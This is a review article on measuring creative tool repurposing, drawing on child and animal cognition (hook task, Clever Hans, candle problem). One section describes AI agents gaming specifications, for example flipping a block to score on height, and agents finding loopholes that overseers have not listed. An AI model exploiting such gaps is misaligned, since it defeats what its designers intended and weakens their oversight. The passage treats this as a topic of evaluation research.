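# Measuring creative tool repurposing in AI agents with methods from animal and child cognition

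## What tool repurposing is and why success alone does not show it

Tool repurposing means using an object for something other than its usual function. For example, a person with no scissors in reach might slit the tape on a parcel with a door key. Psychologists have studied this ability in children and animals for decades, and AI researchers now test language models and software agents for it.

Opening a taped box with a key doesn't show how the person came to use the key that way. They may have reasoned that a thin, hard edge would cut a strip of stretched plastic, or once watched a parent do it, or already failed with a thumbnail and a pen. The cut tape looks the same in each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who study apes, on the general point that very different mental processes can lie behind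 exactly the same behaviour.

### The terms, applied to the key

The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance". In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he defined affordances as what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. More narrowly, an affordance is an action that an object or environment makes possible for a given agent. It depends on the agent as well as the object. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, and a seat for an adult does not work as a seat for a small child. Gibson also noted that a rigid object with a sharp edge affords cutting and scraping, so the key affords both to anyone with fingers to hold it.

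Objects have many affordances at once. Gibson's stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or a pendulum bob. A typical situation contains thousands of affordances, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and people notice very few of them. Theorists still argue over whether affordances are properties of objects or relations between objects and animals, and the design theorist Donald Norman used the word for something in the mind. Gibson's usage suits experiments better because on his account the key affords cutting whether or not anybody notices, so an experimenter can put an affordance in a room and see who finds it. An *unintended affordance* is one that the designer of an object, task or environment did not plan for, such as the cutting edge of a key made to open a lock.

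Researchers have long disagreed about how to define *tool use*. The most influential definition comes from the catalogue *Animal Tool Behavior*, and Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues (2021) quote and criticise it in *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*. Roughly, an animal uses a tool when it holds a loose or freely movable object, orients it properly and thereby changes the form, position or condition of something else (or of itself) more efficiently. The key easily meets this definition. On the loose readings now common, the sticks that dogs chew also meet it, and one recent paper presented that chewing as dental hygiene. Colbourne and colleagues prefer a stricter notion, "tooling", in which the user must deliberately manage the contact between a held object and its target. They found that only 81 of the catalogue's 201 varieties of tool use met it. The catalogue's definition does not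 address what the user understands, so a hard-wired habit and an invention both count as tool use.

*Tool manufacture* is making or reshaping a tool, whether or not someone showed the maker how. Some work on children, such as *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge*, uses the term only for making a tool after a demonstration. Nobody reshaped the key, so this example does not involve manufacture, but it would if the person had first filed the tip to a point.

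*Tool innovation* is working out a new tool or tool use without a demonstration or teaching. Colbourne, Auersperg and Beck (2024), in *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task*, similarly describe innovation as solving a problem independently, with no social learning and no model solution. They call the difference between what children can invent and what they can copy an "innovation gap", which is clear when children must bend a pipe cleaner into a hook.

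Anyone who knows what keys are for can see that a person opening a parcel with one is repurposing it. But nobody can tell by watching whether the person is innovating, because that depends partly on the person's past. A woman who opens parcels with a key because her father did is repurposing the key without innovating. Researchers mostly want to know about innovation, but they observe repurposing, so much of the psychologists' work is finding ways to infer one from the other.

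Researchers have to control for *prior exposure*, which is any earlier experience, including an AI model's training data, that could have supplied all or part of the solution. Prior exposure can also hinder the solver through *functional fixedness*, which is difficulty in seeing a new use for an object because one knows its usual use or has just seen it. A *latent solution* is a behaviour that individuals of a species can develop without copying its form from others. When children in several cultures, given the right materials and no demonstration, invent a tool use that already exists elsewhere, *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* takes this as a sign that the behaviour lies within the species' general physical and cognitive abilities. This is evidence that the children did not copy the behaviour, but it does not show how each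 child arrived at it.

### Four routes to the same success

A solver can arrive at the slit tape by recalling a known solution, by trial and error, by transfer from a similar case, or by inference from the object's properties.

Recall is hard to detect because a solver who remembers that keys can open parcels will use the key immediately and without mistakes, and so might a very good reasoner. One way to tell them apart is to change the situation, for example by offering a key with worn, rounded edges beside an unfamiliar metal bracket with a sharp edge. A solver relying on memory will pick up the key, while one attending to edges will pick up the bracket. Another way is to test solvers who cannot have met the solution before.

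With AI models this means the training data, which raises two problems. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists both in a 2025 lecture published as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. *Contamination* is the presence of a test's problems or answers in the training data. *Approximate retrieval*, Subbarao Kambhampati's term, is when a model has never met the exact question but can piece an answer together from similar questions and answers. A newly written puzzle about a key and a parcel avoids contamination, but a model may still solve it by approximate retrieval.

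An animal's mistakes can reveal that it solved a problem by trial and error. *Innovative problem solving in macaws* discusses an older experiment in which capuchin monkeys had to push one short stick in behind another to reach a reward. Three of them succeeded, but only after repeatedly making the mistake of inserting sticks from both sides. This suggested that they did not picture the finished arrangement and were inserting sticks until something worked. The apparatus needed only two sticks from one side, so a monkey could easily succeed by luck. To make lucky success less likely, the macaw experiment required at least four insertions from the same side to bring the reward within reach.

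The record of attempts is only useful if it is complete. A person who ruined three parcels last week will look skilled today. Similarly, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats actions that earned reward, may have had nearly all its failures during training, and those will not appear in the test log.

**Transfer** means carrying over a method from a case that resembles the new one. The key-user, for example, may have opened letters with a butter knife. If success comes from transfer, it should depend on how closely the earlier cases resemble the new one, which an experimenter can vary directly. *Ratcheting up tool innovation in Goffin's cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana)* describes two groups of birds that had the same total number of trials with the same hook. One group used it in three tasks, pulling upwards in one, towards themselves in another and downwards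 in the last. The control group used it only in the upward task. Both groups then faced an untrained problem. Because they had practised equally with the tool, a difference between the groups would point to the variety of their experience.

**Inference** from an object's properties makes the most demanding prediction. The solver should choose objects by the property that makes them effective, even when they look unfamiliar, and should ignore that property when it no longer matters. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, crows that had learned about tools for dropping, where weight matters, then had to choose among sticks and stick-like objects of different weights, where it did not. A bird following a rule such as "attend to weight whenever food is out of reach" would still sort heavy from light, whereas one that understood the mechanics would apply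 what it had learned only to tasks that worked the same way.

Recall and transfer can both produce the sudden, unpractised success that is often taken as a sign of insight. They also meet one widely used definition of insight, which requires little more than a new response that appears suddenly without trial and error. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* reports that New Caledonian crows that dropped stones spontaneously did not attend to the objects' weight, so they performed the right action without the understanding an onlooker would naturally credit them with.

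For this reason Alex Taylor and colleagues, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, want researchers to move from "success testing" to "signature testing", which looks at the whole pattern of a solver's errors, limits and biases. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* points out that an animal that reasons well can still make errors because of low motivation, poor self-restraint or bad eyesight. When dogs failed a standard test of whether they can keep track of hidden objects, for example, researchers concluded that dogs lacked the ability. Later work found that the container used to move the reward had distracted the dogs. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) retell this episode in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* as a warning to people who test AI.

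In animal research, Morgan's Canon favors the simplest explanation when the evidence is unclear. Many philosophers now reject it as a general rule. They argue that "simpler" is often ambiguous and that an explanation needs evidence of its own before it becomes the default. The same applies to AI. "It was in the training data" is a hypothesis, often a good one, and its predictions can fail. A solver can also combine different routes to a solution, such as getting the idea of an edge from the butter knife and finding the right angle by trial and error.

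### Clever Hans

The classic example of why controls matter is Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in 1904 for tapping out the answers to sums, reading the clock and identifying pieces of music. Fraud seemed unlikely, since the horse performed even when his owner, von Osten, was away, and an official inquiry that year judged the abilities genuine. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the experiments that overturned this verdict.

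Pfungst's first decisive control was to keep the questioner from knowing the answer. He showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see. Hans answered correctly in 8% of these 49 trials, compared with 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. In an arithmetic test, two men each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness could not explain the failures.

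The other decisive control blocked the horse's view of the questioner. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner and in 89% of the 56 where he could, so the blinders themselves did not impair him. Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were making these movements. Pfungst could get any answer he wanted by making them on purpose.

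Weak controls had suggested that Hans could answer without seeing. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials no one could tell whether the horse had seen anything. Von Osten counted such trials as trials without sight, so Hans would have been right about half the time while supposedly blind. Von Osten also theorized that Hans could hear unspoken thoughts, and he tested this by blocking the sound. His results matched his predictions almost exactly, but Pfungst could not reproduce them.

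Tests of repurposing can give away the answer too. An experimenter who sets out only a taped box and a key has nearly told the solver what to do, and a written puzzle that mentions the key's "thin metal edge" does the same. Answers can also leak without a person giving hints. Mitchell and colleagues gave three leading reasoning models of 2025 a set of coloured-grid puzzles and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the answer. When the models answered correctly, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' other correct answers came with rules that were wrong, or that fitted the examples but missed the intended concept.

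### Unintended affordances and specification gaming

An AI agent usually works towards something its designers can score, such as a reward or a set of passed tests. Specification gaming means scoring well on a task as specified, but in a way its designers did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 examples in *Specification gaming*. In one, an agent flipped a toy block over because the reward depended on the height of the block's underside.

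For this to happen, what the scoring rule rewards must differ from what the designers want, the environment must allow an action that exploits the difference, and the agent must find that action and take it. Finding it means discovering an unintended affordance, the same feat as seeing that a key can be used as a blade, but this is only one of the conditions. When someone opens a parcel with a key, everybody gets the outcome they wanted. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar comparison with Move 37, a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that astonished experts and was simply a good move. They place it on the same spectrum as the flipped block and admit that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart.

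Designers struggle to list unintended affordances in advance, because the assumptions that fail tend to be ones they didn't know they were making. So it matters somewhat in practice which of the four routes an agent uses. If an agent can only recall exploits that people have already written about, its overseers can read the same literature and patch the holes. An agent that infers what its surroundings allow may find holes that nobody has listed. Both agents could get the same score on a test made of well-known tricks.

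### Capability and propensity

The last step, taking the action once it is found, concerns propensity rather than capability. *Capability* is what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *Propensity* is how often a system does something when free to choose. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes it as what a system tends to do. A person with both scissors and a key on the table will probably use the scissors, and that choice doesn't show whether they could have managed with the key.

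Ability and propensity also affect success differently. In the usual statistical model of test performance, the chance of success is $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$, where $\theta$ is the solver's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the item, $a$ the steepness of the curve and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this model is wrong for propensities, where too much can be as bad as too little. They multiply two such curves, $\sigma(a(\theta-b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u-\theta))$, with some rescaling, so that success is likely only while the propensity $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Readiness to repurpose things seems likely to fit this model. An assistant with none of it gives up when the scissors are missing,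 and one with too much treats every rule and fixture as something it can alter to finish the task.

In their experiments on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. But none of the four propensities they measured concerned tools. The later battery by Romero and colleagues includes 28 propensities, and none of those concern tools either, though openness to new experiences is perhaps the closest.

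If a test contains a loophole but doesn't tell the agent to look for it, an agent that ignores the loophole in a hundred runs may never have noticed it, or may have noticed it every time and done the job as intended. Additional runs with an explicit instruction to look for loopholes can separate these cases, provided that the agent tries when told to.

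## Tool-making experiments with children

Most of what psychologists know about tool innovation in children comes from one puzzle, the hook task. Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011), in *Making tools isn’t child’s play*, adapted it from an experiment in which a crow named Betty bent a wire and used it to lift a bucket out of a tube. Unexpectedly, most children under 8 fail the task, although nearly all can make the tool after watching someone else make one.

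### The procedure

Cutting, Apperly and Beck (2011), in *Why do Children Lack the Flexibility to Innovate Tools?*, describe the task. A transparent tube, 22 cm tall and 4 cm wide, stands on a cardboard base. A small bucket with a wire handle sits at the bottom of the tube and holds a sticker. The experimenter tells the child that they can keep the sticker if they get it out. She then brings out a straight pipe cleaner and a piece of string, each 29 cm long, and says they may help.

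The string is a distractor that is too limp to lift the bucket, so a child who tries it first has probably not recognized which material is useful. Few children make this mistake. In one group of 24 children aged 4 to 5, 21 touched the pipe cleaner first. The original version of the task also included small matchsticks. A few adults attached one to the pipe cleaner to make an upside-down T, which works as well as a hook, so Cutting and colleagues left the matchsticks out of their first experiment.

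To pass, the child must bend the pipe cleaner into a hook and lift out the bucket with it within one minute. The experimenter may offer neutral prompts, such as asking how the child might get the sticker out, but she gives no feedback. If the child fails, the experimenter says "watch this", bends the end of a second pipe cleaner into a hook and invites the child to try again. She keeps her own hook and never puts it in the tube. The first attempt tests innovation, and the attempt after the demonstration tests manufacture.

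A child who had heard the solution from another child would spoil the test, so teachers ask their classes to keep the game secret. Cutting and colleagues excluded one child who had watched a classmate take the test. They could not control what children had learned in craft lessons, and they assumed that every child had used pipe cleaners at school.

Some children get the bucket out without making a hook, by dragging or levering it up the side of the tube with a straight pipe cleaner. In the second of three studies in *The effect of prior experience on children's tool innovation* (Whalley, Cutting and Beck, 2017), nine children got the bucket out without making any tool. The researchers wanted to know about tool making, so they excluded these nine and kept 51 others in the sample, even though the nine had found an unintended affordance of the apparatus and had solved the problem by any ordinary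 standard.

### The first experiments and their controls

In the first of three experiments that Beck and colleagues ran in 2011, children aged 4 to 7 chose between a straight pipe cleaner and one already bent into a hook. Even the 4-year-olds picked the hook more often than chance. Rawlings (2022), in *After a decade of tool innovation, what comes next?*, gives the overall figure as 80%. This makes it unlikely that children fail to make a hook because they don't know what shape would work, though recognising a ready-made hook is easier than thinking of one.

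The second experiment was the hook task. The children were aged 3 to 10, and a group of 16-year-olds served as the "mature" comparison. Children under 5 rarely made a hook. After the demonstration, almost all the children who had failed, including 3-year-olds, made a hook and used it correctly, so they evidently had the dexterity to do it.

*The Puzzling Difficulty of Tool Innovation* (Cutting, Apperly and colleagues, 2014), a later study of 110 children aged 4 to 6, makes that control look less secure. In this study, 54 children needed the bending demonstration, and only 28 of them made a hook after it. These 54 had already failed twice, so they were not a typical group. Still, clumsiness or waning attention may explain some failures among the youngest children.

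The third experiment added a warm-up in which children handled the materials before they were given the problem. In the version Cutting and colleagues describe, the child winds a pipe cleaner around a pen, slides it off and sees that it keeps its shape. The warm-up did not improve performance, so not knowing that a pipe cleaner bends does not fully explain the children's difficulty.

In 2011, Cutting and colleagues tested whether children know that the material bends but think they aren't supposed to bend it. A puppet told about half of the 92 children that he had things that could help, and the rest that he had things they could "make something with". Among 6- to 7-year-olds, 8 of 23 made a hook after the first instruction and 12 of 25 after the second. Among 4- to 5-year-olds, the figures were 1 of 22 and 2 of 22. Neither difference was statistically significant. With groups this small,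 the study could have missed a modest benefit for the older children, but permission was clearly not enough for most of the younger ones.

In the same experiments, children who failed seldom altered the materials during the minute. In the first experiment's hook task, only 18% of the younger children who failed and 26% of the older ones did so. Some kept poking with the same useless object, and in the second experiment 24 of the 41 younger children who failed did this for the whole minute. Most successful children made a hook straight away or after one failed insertion. Cutting and colleagues took this as a sign of insight rather than trial and error, but children who recalled a pipe-cleaner hook made earlier would behave the same way.

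### How success changes with age

Beck, Cutting and colleagues (2014), in *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?*, report that 7% of children aged 4 to 5 and 36% of those aged 5 to 6 succeeded in the 2011 experiment. Beck, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking*, note that success then plateaus between ages 5 to 6 and ages 7 to 8. In published samples from this age range, between a third and a half of children typically succeed. Cutting's draft chapter, *Why do children lack flexibility when making tools?*, gives success rates in the 2011 experiment of just over half by age 8 and 80% by age 10. According to Rawlings, almost a third of 11-year-olds still fail, while adults perform at ceiling.

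These figures are hard to reconcile with the abstract of the 2011 paper, which states that 8-year-olds performed at mature levels. Part of the discrepancy comes from how age groups are labelled. Rawlings's statement that about half succeed refers to 7- to 8-year-olds, the last group on the plateau. *Can object exploration or explanation-generation facilitate innovative problem-solving in 5–7-year-olds?* (Neilson, Cutting and Tecwyn, 2026) summarizes the success rate of 8- to 9-year-olds as somewhat higher, at 60–65%.

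The rest of the discrepancy is probably statistical. "Mature" most likely means that the 8-year-olds did not differ reliably from the 16-year-olds, and small groups can differ a good deal without the difference being statistically significant. If each group had ten members, and six of the younger ones succeeded compared with all ten of the older ones, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, would give p ≈ 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. So the abstract's wording is a poor guide to how many 8-year-olds pass. Beck's own group wrote in 2014 that only around half of children succeed by the age of 8.

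### Other transformations

To test whether children's difficulty was limited to making hooks, Cutting and colleagues built a second task that needed the opposite action. They put a pompom with a sticker on it in the middle of a horizontal tube and gave the child a pipe cleaner folded in half, which made it too short to reach the pompom. The child had to straighten the pipe cleaner and push the pompom out.

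Straightening a folded pipe cleaner was easier for children than making a hook, but many still failed. In the larger of the two experiments, 18 of 44 younger children and 34 of 48 older ones solved the straightening task, while only 3 and 20 solved the hook task. These figures may overstate the children's success, because a folded pipe cleaner sometimes straightens by itself when someone pushes with it, and the researchers counted every straightening as a success. Solving one task, or seeing its solution, did not help children with the other.

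Children also struggle when the materials change. In studies that Beck and colleagues reviewed in 2016, children had trouble flattening a pliable sheet to make a shelf, and no 4-year-old in another experiment thought of bending a strip of wood into a loop to pull in a platform. Children also have trouble with a task in which they must pour water into a tube to float a peanut to the top.

Colbourne, Auersperg and Beck suggest that such problems are hard because of the number of spatial relations a child has to manage. They built two versions of a "sticker slide" task, one requiring two tools in sequence and the other requiring both at once. Children aged 4 to 9 found both versions difficult, and no child in the youngest group solved the version that required both tools at once.

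### Hints and earlier experience

Researchers can give a child part of the solution as a hint and see from the child's response which part was missing. Cutting and colleagues used two hints in their 2014 study of hook making. The first was practice at bending, which half of the children did before trying the task. Only 13 of the 110 children succeeded, 7 with practice and 6 without. The experimenter then showed a finished hook to the children who had failed, without showing them how to make it, and gave them another 30 seconds.

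Among the 5- to 6-year-olds who had practised bending, 18 of the remaining 22 now made a hook, compared with 9 of 24 who had not practised. Bending practice had not helped by itself, but it helped these children once they knew what shape to aim for. Among the 4- to 5-year-olds, 10 of 27 made a hook with practice and 6 of 24 without, which is not a significant difference. Cutting and colleagues concluded that the older children could combine knowledge of bending with knowledge of the shape but did not recall both without help, while the younger children could not combine them even when an adult had just supplied both.

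The abstract describes the younger children as performing "at floor", which is a little harsh, because 37% of those who had practised made a hook after seeing one, and none of them had done so before. Whalley and colleagues make a similar criticism, and their own results are more favourable to the children. They let some children use a ready-made hook to get the bucket out, then took it away and offered a straight pipe cleaner. Other children only looked at a hook, either before their first attempt or after failing it.

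| Experience with a ready-made hook | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Study 1, first trial) | 0 of 13 | 9 of 15 |
| Used one first (Study 1, first trial) | 9 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Used one before the first attempt (Study 3) | 17 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Used one after failing (Study 3) | 15 of 23 | 22 of 24 |
| Saw one before the first attempt (Study 3) | 7 of 23 | 17 of 24 |
| Saw one after failing (Study 3) | 14 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

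The two rows for help after failing include the few children who succeeded on their first attempt and needed no help. Those first attempts also give a better baseline than the small control group in Study 1. Only 4 of 47 younger children and 14 of 48 older ones made a hook before they had seen or used one. Against that baseline, every kind of experience helped a great deal. For the younger children, using a hook first worked better than looking at one first. A separate comparison, Study 2, found no sign that children benefited further from choosing the hook over a straight pipe cleaner before using it. Simple repetition didn't help either, as the success rate in Study 1 hardly changed over three trials.

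Most of these children could therefore work out how to make a hook but lacked the idea of one, which a single minute of earlier experience could supply. A tester who didn't know about that experience would have badly overestimated how many 4-year-olds can invent the tool.

Some hints work less well. In an experiment by Neldner and colleagues that Cutting describes in the draft chapter, children aged 3 to 5 received a pipe cleaner with a hook at one end and a curl at the other that kept it from entering the tube. When the hook was visible, 45% made a working tool, compared with 14% when it was hidden. But in *Is tool modification more difficult than innovation?* (2019), Cutting and colleagues gave children a straight pipe cleaner and a hook that was too big for the tube, and fewer of them made a working tool than in a group given two straight pipe cleaners. The children with the hook kept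 choosing it and seldom fixed it, possibly because children expect adults to give them things that work.

### Retention and transfer

Beck, Cutting and colleagues returned to one school three months after testing 53 of its children. At the first visit, none of the 4- to 5-year-olds and 16% of the 5- to 6-year-olds made a hook unaided, and most of those who failed then saw demonstrations. At the second visit, 71% of the younger group and 68% of the older group made one without help. Age cannot explain the improvement, because the younger group was still well below the age the older group had been at the first visit. However, the study had no comparison group of untaught children, and classmates could have discussed the task between visits.

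In a second study, each child tried three versions of the problem, with tubes, buckets and pipe cleaners of various shapes and colours. Children who failed a version then saw a demonstration. Success among the 5- to 6-year-olds rose from 5% on the first version to 86% on later ones. Younger children reached about 50%, though the improvement was not statistically reliable.

The researchers then kept the tube the same but changed the material between trials. Children had a pipe cleaner on one trial, and on the other a wooden rod with holes in it and some shorter rods, one of which fitted into an end hole to make a hook. If children had learned that the tube needs a hook, the first trial should have helped with the second. Among 146 children aged 4 to 7, it made no measurable difference in either direction, so they had learned something closer to a way to use pipe cleaners.

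This result limits what one can conclude from Whalley's. Handling a hook does give a child an idea, but perhaps only that of making another hook from the same material. The wooden version also required a new action, pushing one piece into another, so a child might have realised that a hook was needed but not seen how to build it. Showing children the finished wooden hook, as Cutting and colleagues did with pipe cleaners, would help distinguish these possibilities.

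### Why it is difficult

Children know that a hook would work and that pipe cleaners bend, but they still fail to make one. Cutting and colleagues think this is because tool innovation is an *ill-structured problem*. A well-structured problem specifies the starting point, the goal and the permitted ways of getting from one to the other, as when a child chooses between a straight pipe cleaner and a hook. In the hook task, the child knows the start and the goal but has to work out the step between them.

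This description is accurate, but it risks being circular as an explanation, because any task that requires innovation must leave out that step. An experimenter who supplied it would be giving a demonstration. The account therefore needs independent evidence. Cutting and colleagues wrote in 2011 that it would be supported if children who do well on other ill-structured problems were more likely to make a hook, even after controlling for intelligence and simpler mental skills.

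Beck, Williams and colleagues looked for such a link in 43 children aged 6 to 8, of whom 20 solved the hook task. Their ill-structured problem was the Six Parts Test, which gives a child five minutes to do some of each of six jobs. The child doesn't have time to finish them all and may not do two jobs of the same type in a row. Scores on this test did not predict which children made a hook, and neither did tests of *executive function*, the mental control people use to hold back an impulse, keep information in mind or switch between rules. The only significant predictor was the score on a picture-vocabulary test, which the researchers had included as a rough proxy for general intelligence. Children who solved the hook task averaged 74.5 on it, and the others averaged 64.6.

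Forty children aged 5 to 7 also took tests of *divergent thinking*, the ability to produce many different ideas. They turned blank circles into as many different drawings as they could, then listed things to do with a brick and with a blanket. Nineteen of the children solved the hook task, but neither the number of drawings nor the number of uses predicted which ones. This casts doubt on listing uses for a brick as a measure of practical inventiveness, although the hook task calls for one idea that works, and a long list of ideas might not include it.

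These null results call for some caution because a study of about 40 children with a yes-or-no outcome can easily miss a moderate relationship. The vocabulary result might also be a fluke, as one significant predictor among seven. But children were also no more successful in experiments that tried to reduce the demands on self-control, either by making them wait before starting or by regularly prompting them to try another strategy.

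Rawlings and Legare, in *Toddlers, Tools, and Tech*, a 2021 review, argue that no single ability will explain why children innovate better with age, because innovation needs several abilities to work together. The first of their three steps is recognising the problem, which in the hook task means understanding that the experimenter wants the bucket out and that a hand won't reach it. This requires causal reasoning, which even preschoolers can do fairly well. The second step, probably the most demanding, is generating a solution. The child has to think of a hook, plan how to make it, keep the goal in mind and abandon the string if it isn't working. This draws on creativity, planning and executive function, which all continue to develop through middle childhood. Children of 9 or 10 can manage multi-step plans that most 4- and 5-year-olds can't.

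The third step is passing the innovation on to other people. Rawlings and Legare include it because an invention that nobody adopts adds nothing to a culture. Children's success after demonstrations suggests that they are good at this step from an early age. However, the hook task tests only the first two steps, and a child can solve it without showing anyone else.

The account fits the slow rise in success better than any single-cause explanation does. It is also hard to refute, because nearly every mental skill improves between ages 4 and 10. Rawlings and Legare acknowledge that similar timing does not establish cause and call for studies that follow the same children over time and give them many different tests.

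In 2026, Neilson and colleagues tested another explanation, that children fail because they don't explore the materials or think through what those materials do. They assigned 83 children aged 5 to 7 to explore the materials beforehand, explain how the materials might help, or do an unrelated activity. While the children worked, the experimenter asked the explaining group why things happened and the other groups what had happened. Each child did the hook task and a second task that involved raising the water level in a tube with heavy objects. Overall, 48.2% solved the hook task and 59% solved the water task, and the groups did not differ significantly.

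Within every group, however, the children who handled the objects more, made discoveries of their own and refined their tools were more likely to make a working hook. So were those who talked about plans and ideas. These were exploratory analyses of what children happened to do, so they don't show that exploration works when children choose it and fails when adults ask for it. A child who is already close to the answer has more reason to keep bending things and talking about it.

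The other study, *It's not who you know*, examined whether social standing affects innovation, since well-connected children might pick up more ideas or feel freer to try them. Children had three minutes on the hook task instead of one, and their position in the peer group did not affect how readily they innovated.

### Children in other cultures

Nearly all of these children were British, and they grow up with ready-made toys and a great deal of instruction. Mark Nielsen and colleagues tested whether Bushman children in South Africa, who make more of their own toys and get less direct teaching, would do better. None of the 24 Bushman children made a hook, and children of the same age in an Australian city did about as badly. Both groups found the task much easier after a demonstration.

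This is good evidence that the difficulty is not peculiar to Western upbringing, but weak evidence that culture makes no difference. The children were only 3 to 5 years old, and when almost all of them fail, researchers cannot tell which group is better. Differences would be easier to see between ages 5 and 10, but Rawlings and Legare note that researchers know little about how the skill develops after age 5 outside Britain and the United States.

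Sheina Lew-Levy and colleagues tested children aged 4 to 12 from BaYaka forager and Bondongo fisher-farmer communities in the Republic of Congo. Because pipe cleaners were unfamiliar there, the researchers handed some out two weeks before the test. Few children solved the hook task, even though they had bent the pipe cleaners into necklaces and bracelets during those two weeks. They clearly knew that the material bends and felt free to bend it. Rawlings suggests that they may not have understood what they were supposed to do. Low scores on an imported puzzle may occur because the puzzle is unfamiliar, and a fair comparison would use materials and problems that each group of children already knows.

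### One task or a general ability

Rawlings thinks the field has relied too heavily on the hook task. The task became popular because it is cheap and quick, distinguishes between children across a wide range of ages, and allows comparisons with animals. To establish that it measures a general ability, researchers would need to show that the same children succeed on different tasks, not just that children as a group find many tasks hard.

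In the wooden-rod experiment, all 146 children did both the wooden and the pipe-cleaner versions. Nine solved both, 24 only the wooden one, 11 only the pipe-cleaner one, and 102 neither. So 45% of those who made a pipe-cleaner hook also made a wooden one, compared with 19% of those who did not. This is a weak link given that the tube, the bucket and the shape of the solution were identical. Beck, Cutting and colleagues point out that it came largely from the many children who failed both. Comparisons between less similar tasks give mixed results. Rawlings describes a British study in which children performed consistently across several measures of tool innovation and creativity, and an American one in which different kinds of creative performance correlated only weakly.

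A single pass or fail under a one-minute limit is also a noisy measure of an individual child. It works better for comparing groups that differ in one respect, such as whether they have already used a hook. The most informative hook studies make this kind of comparison.

It is also unclear which ability the task measures. Rawlings doubts that designing a new tool and using an old one in a new way are the same skill. He counts reshaping a pipe cleaner as using an old tool in a new way, at least for children who know pipe cleaners from craft lessons. That classification seems too broad, because craft pipe cleaners are meant to be bent into shapes. A child who makes a hook from one has invented a tool without having to look past the object's usual function. Children do have to look past it when they need to stand on a toy box, or to tip the tacks out of a carton and use the carton as a shelf.

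## Experiments on functional fixedness in people and apes

The carton of tacks comes from the candle problem, which the psychologist Karl Duncker described in 1945. He gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall so that it could burn. His preferred solution was to attach the box to the wall and stand the candle on it. Some people got the box full of tacks, and others got the box and the tacks separately. People with the full box were less likely to use it as a platform, and slower when they did, according to *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (German and Defeyter, 2000).

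Both groups had the same objects, and everyone already knew that boxes hold things. The full box only reminded people of that use when it didn't help them. Duncker called the resulting difficulty functional fixedness.

### Measuring the cost of knowing the usual use

Fixedness can be detected only through a comparison, because someone who fails the candle problem with a full box might also have failed with an empty one. In *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees*, Ebel, Völter and colleagues (2024) describe two classic ways to make this comparison. In the first, everyone knows what the object is normally for, but only half of them see it used that way just before the problem. In the second, only one group has learned the usual use. In both cases, the difference in performance between the groups measures fixedness.

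This lets the experimenter control prior exposure. Whalley and colleagues also controlled it, using ready-made hooks, to measure how much experience helps, whereas fixedness experiments measure the harm it does. A puzzle that merely has an unusual solution can't measure that harm, and this limitation applies to the AI problem sets whose designers say they require overcoming fixedness.

Defeyter and German (2003), in *Acquiring an understanding of design*, prefer to record which object a child tries first and how long the child takes to select the right one, rather than the total time to solve the problem. They point out that one child may solve a problem quickly by trying every object in turn, while a less fixed child may pick the right object at once but take longer because of fumbling with it.

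### The box and the tower

German and Defeyter turned the candle problem into a game for 60 children aged 5, 6 and 7. Each child had to help Bobo, a toy bear 10 cm tall, reach a toy lion on a shelf 30 cm above the floor. The child had four building blocks, a wooden box and several useless objects, such as a coin and an eraser. A tower of blocks alone was too short, so the child had to turn the box over and build on top of it.

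Half of the children found the other objects inside the box, and half found them next to it. If a child stopped without using the box, the experimenter showed that Bobo still couldn't reach, indicated the box and the remaining objects, and asked whether anything else might help.

| Age | Objects inside the box: solved | Mean time | Objects beside the box: solved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
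| 5 | 60% | 44.5 s | 80% | 55.8 s |
| 6 | 60% | 113.8 s | 90% | 50.7 s |
| 7 | 40% | 115.3 s | 89% | 28.9 s |

The 7-year-olds took about four times as long when the box started out as a container. The 5-year-olds were no slower in that condition than without it, and they needed less than half as long as the older children when the box started out full.

Each group had only about ten children, and the mean times leave out those who never used the box. The mean of 115.3 seconds for 7-year-olds comes from four children. German and Defeyter report that the share of 7-year-olds who solved the problem differed significantly between conditions (one-tailed p = .04), but the two-tailed version of the same test gives a p-value of about .06.

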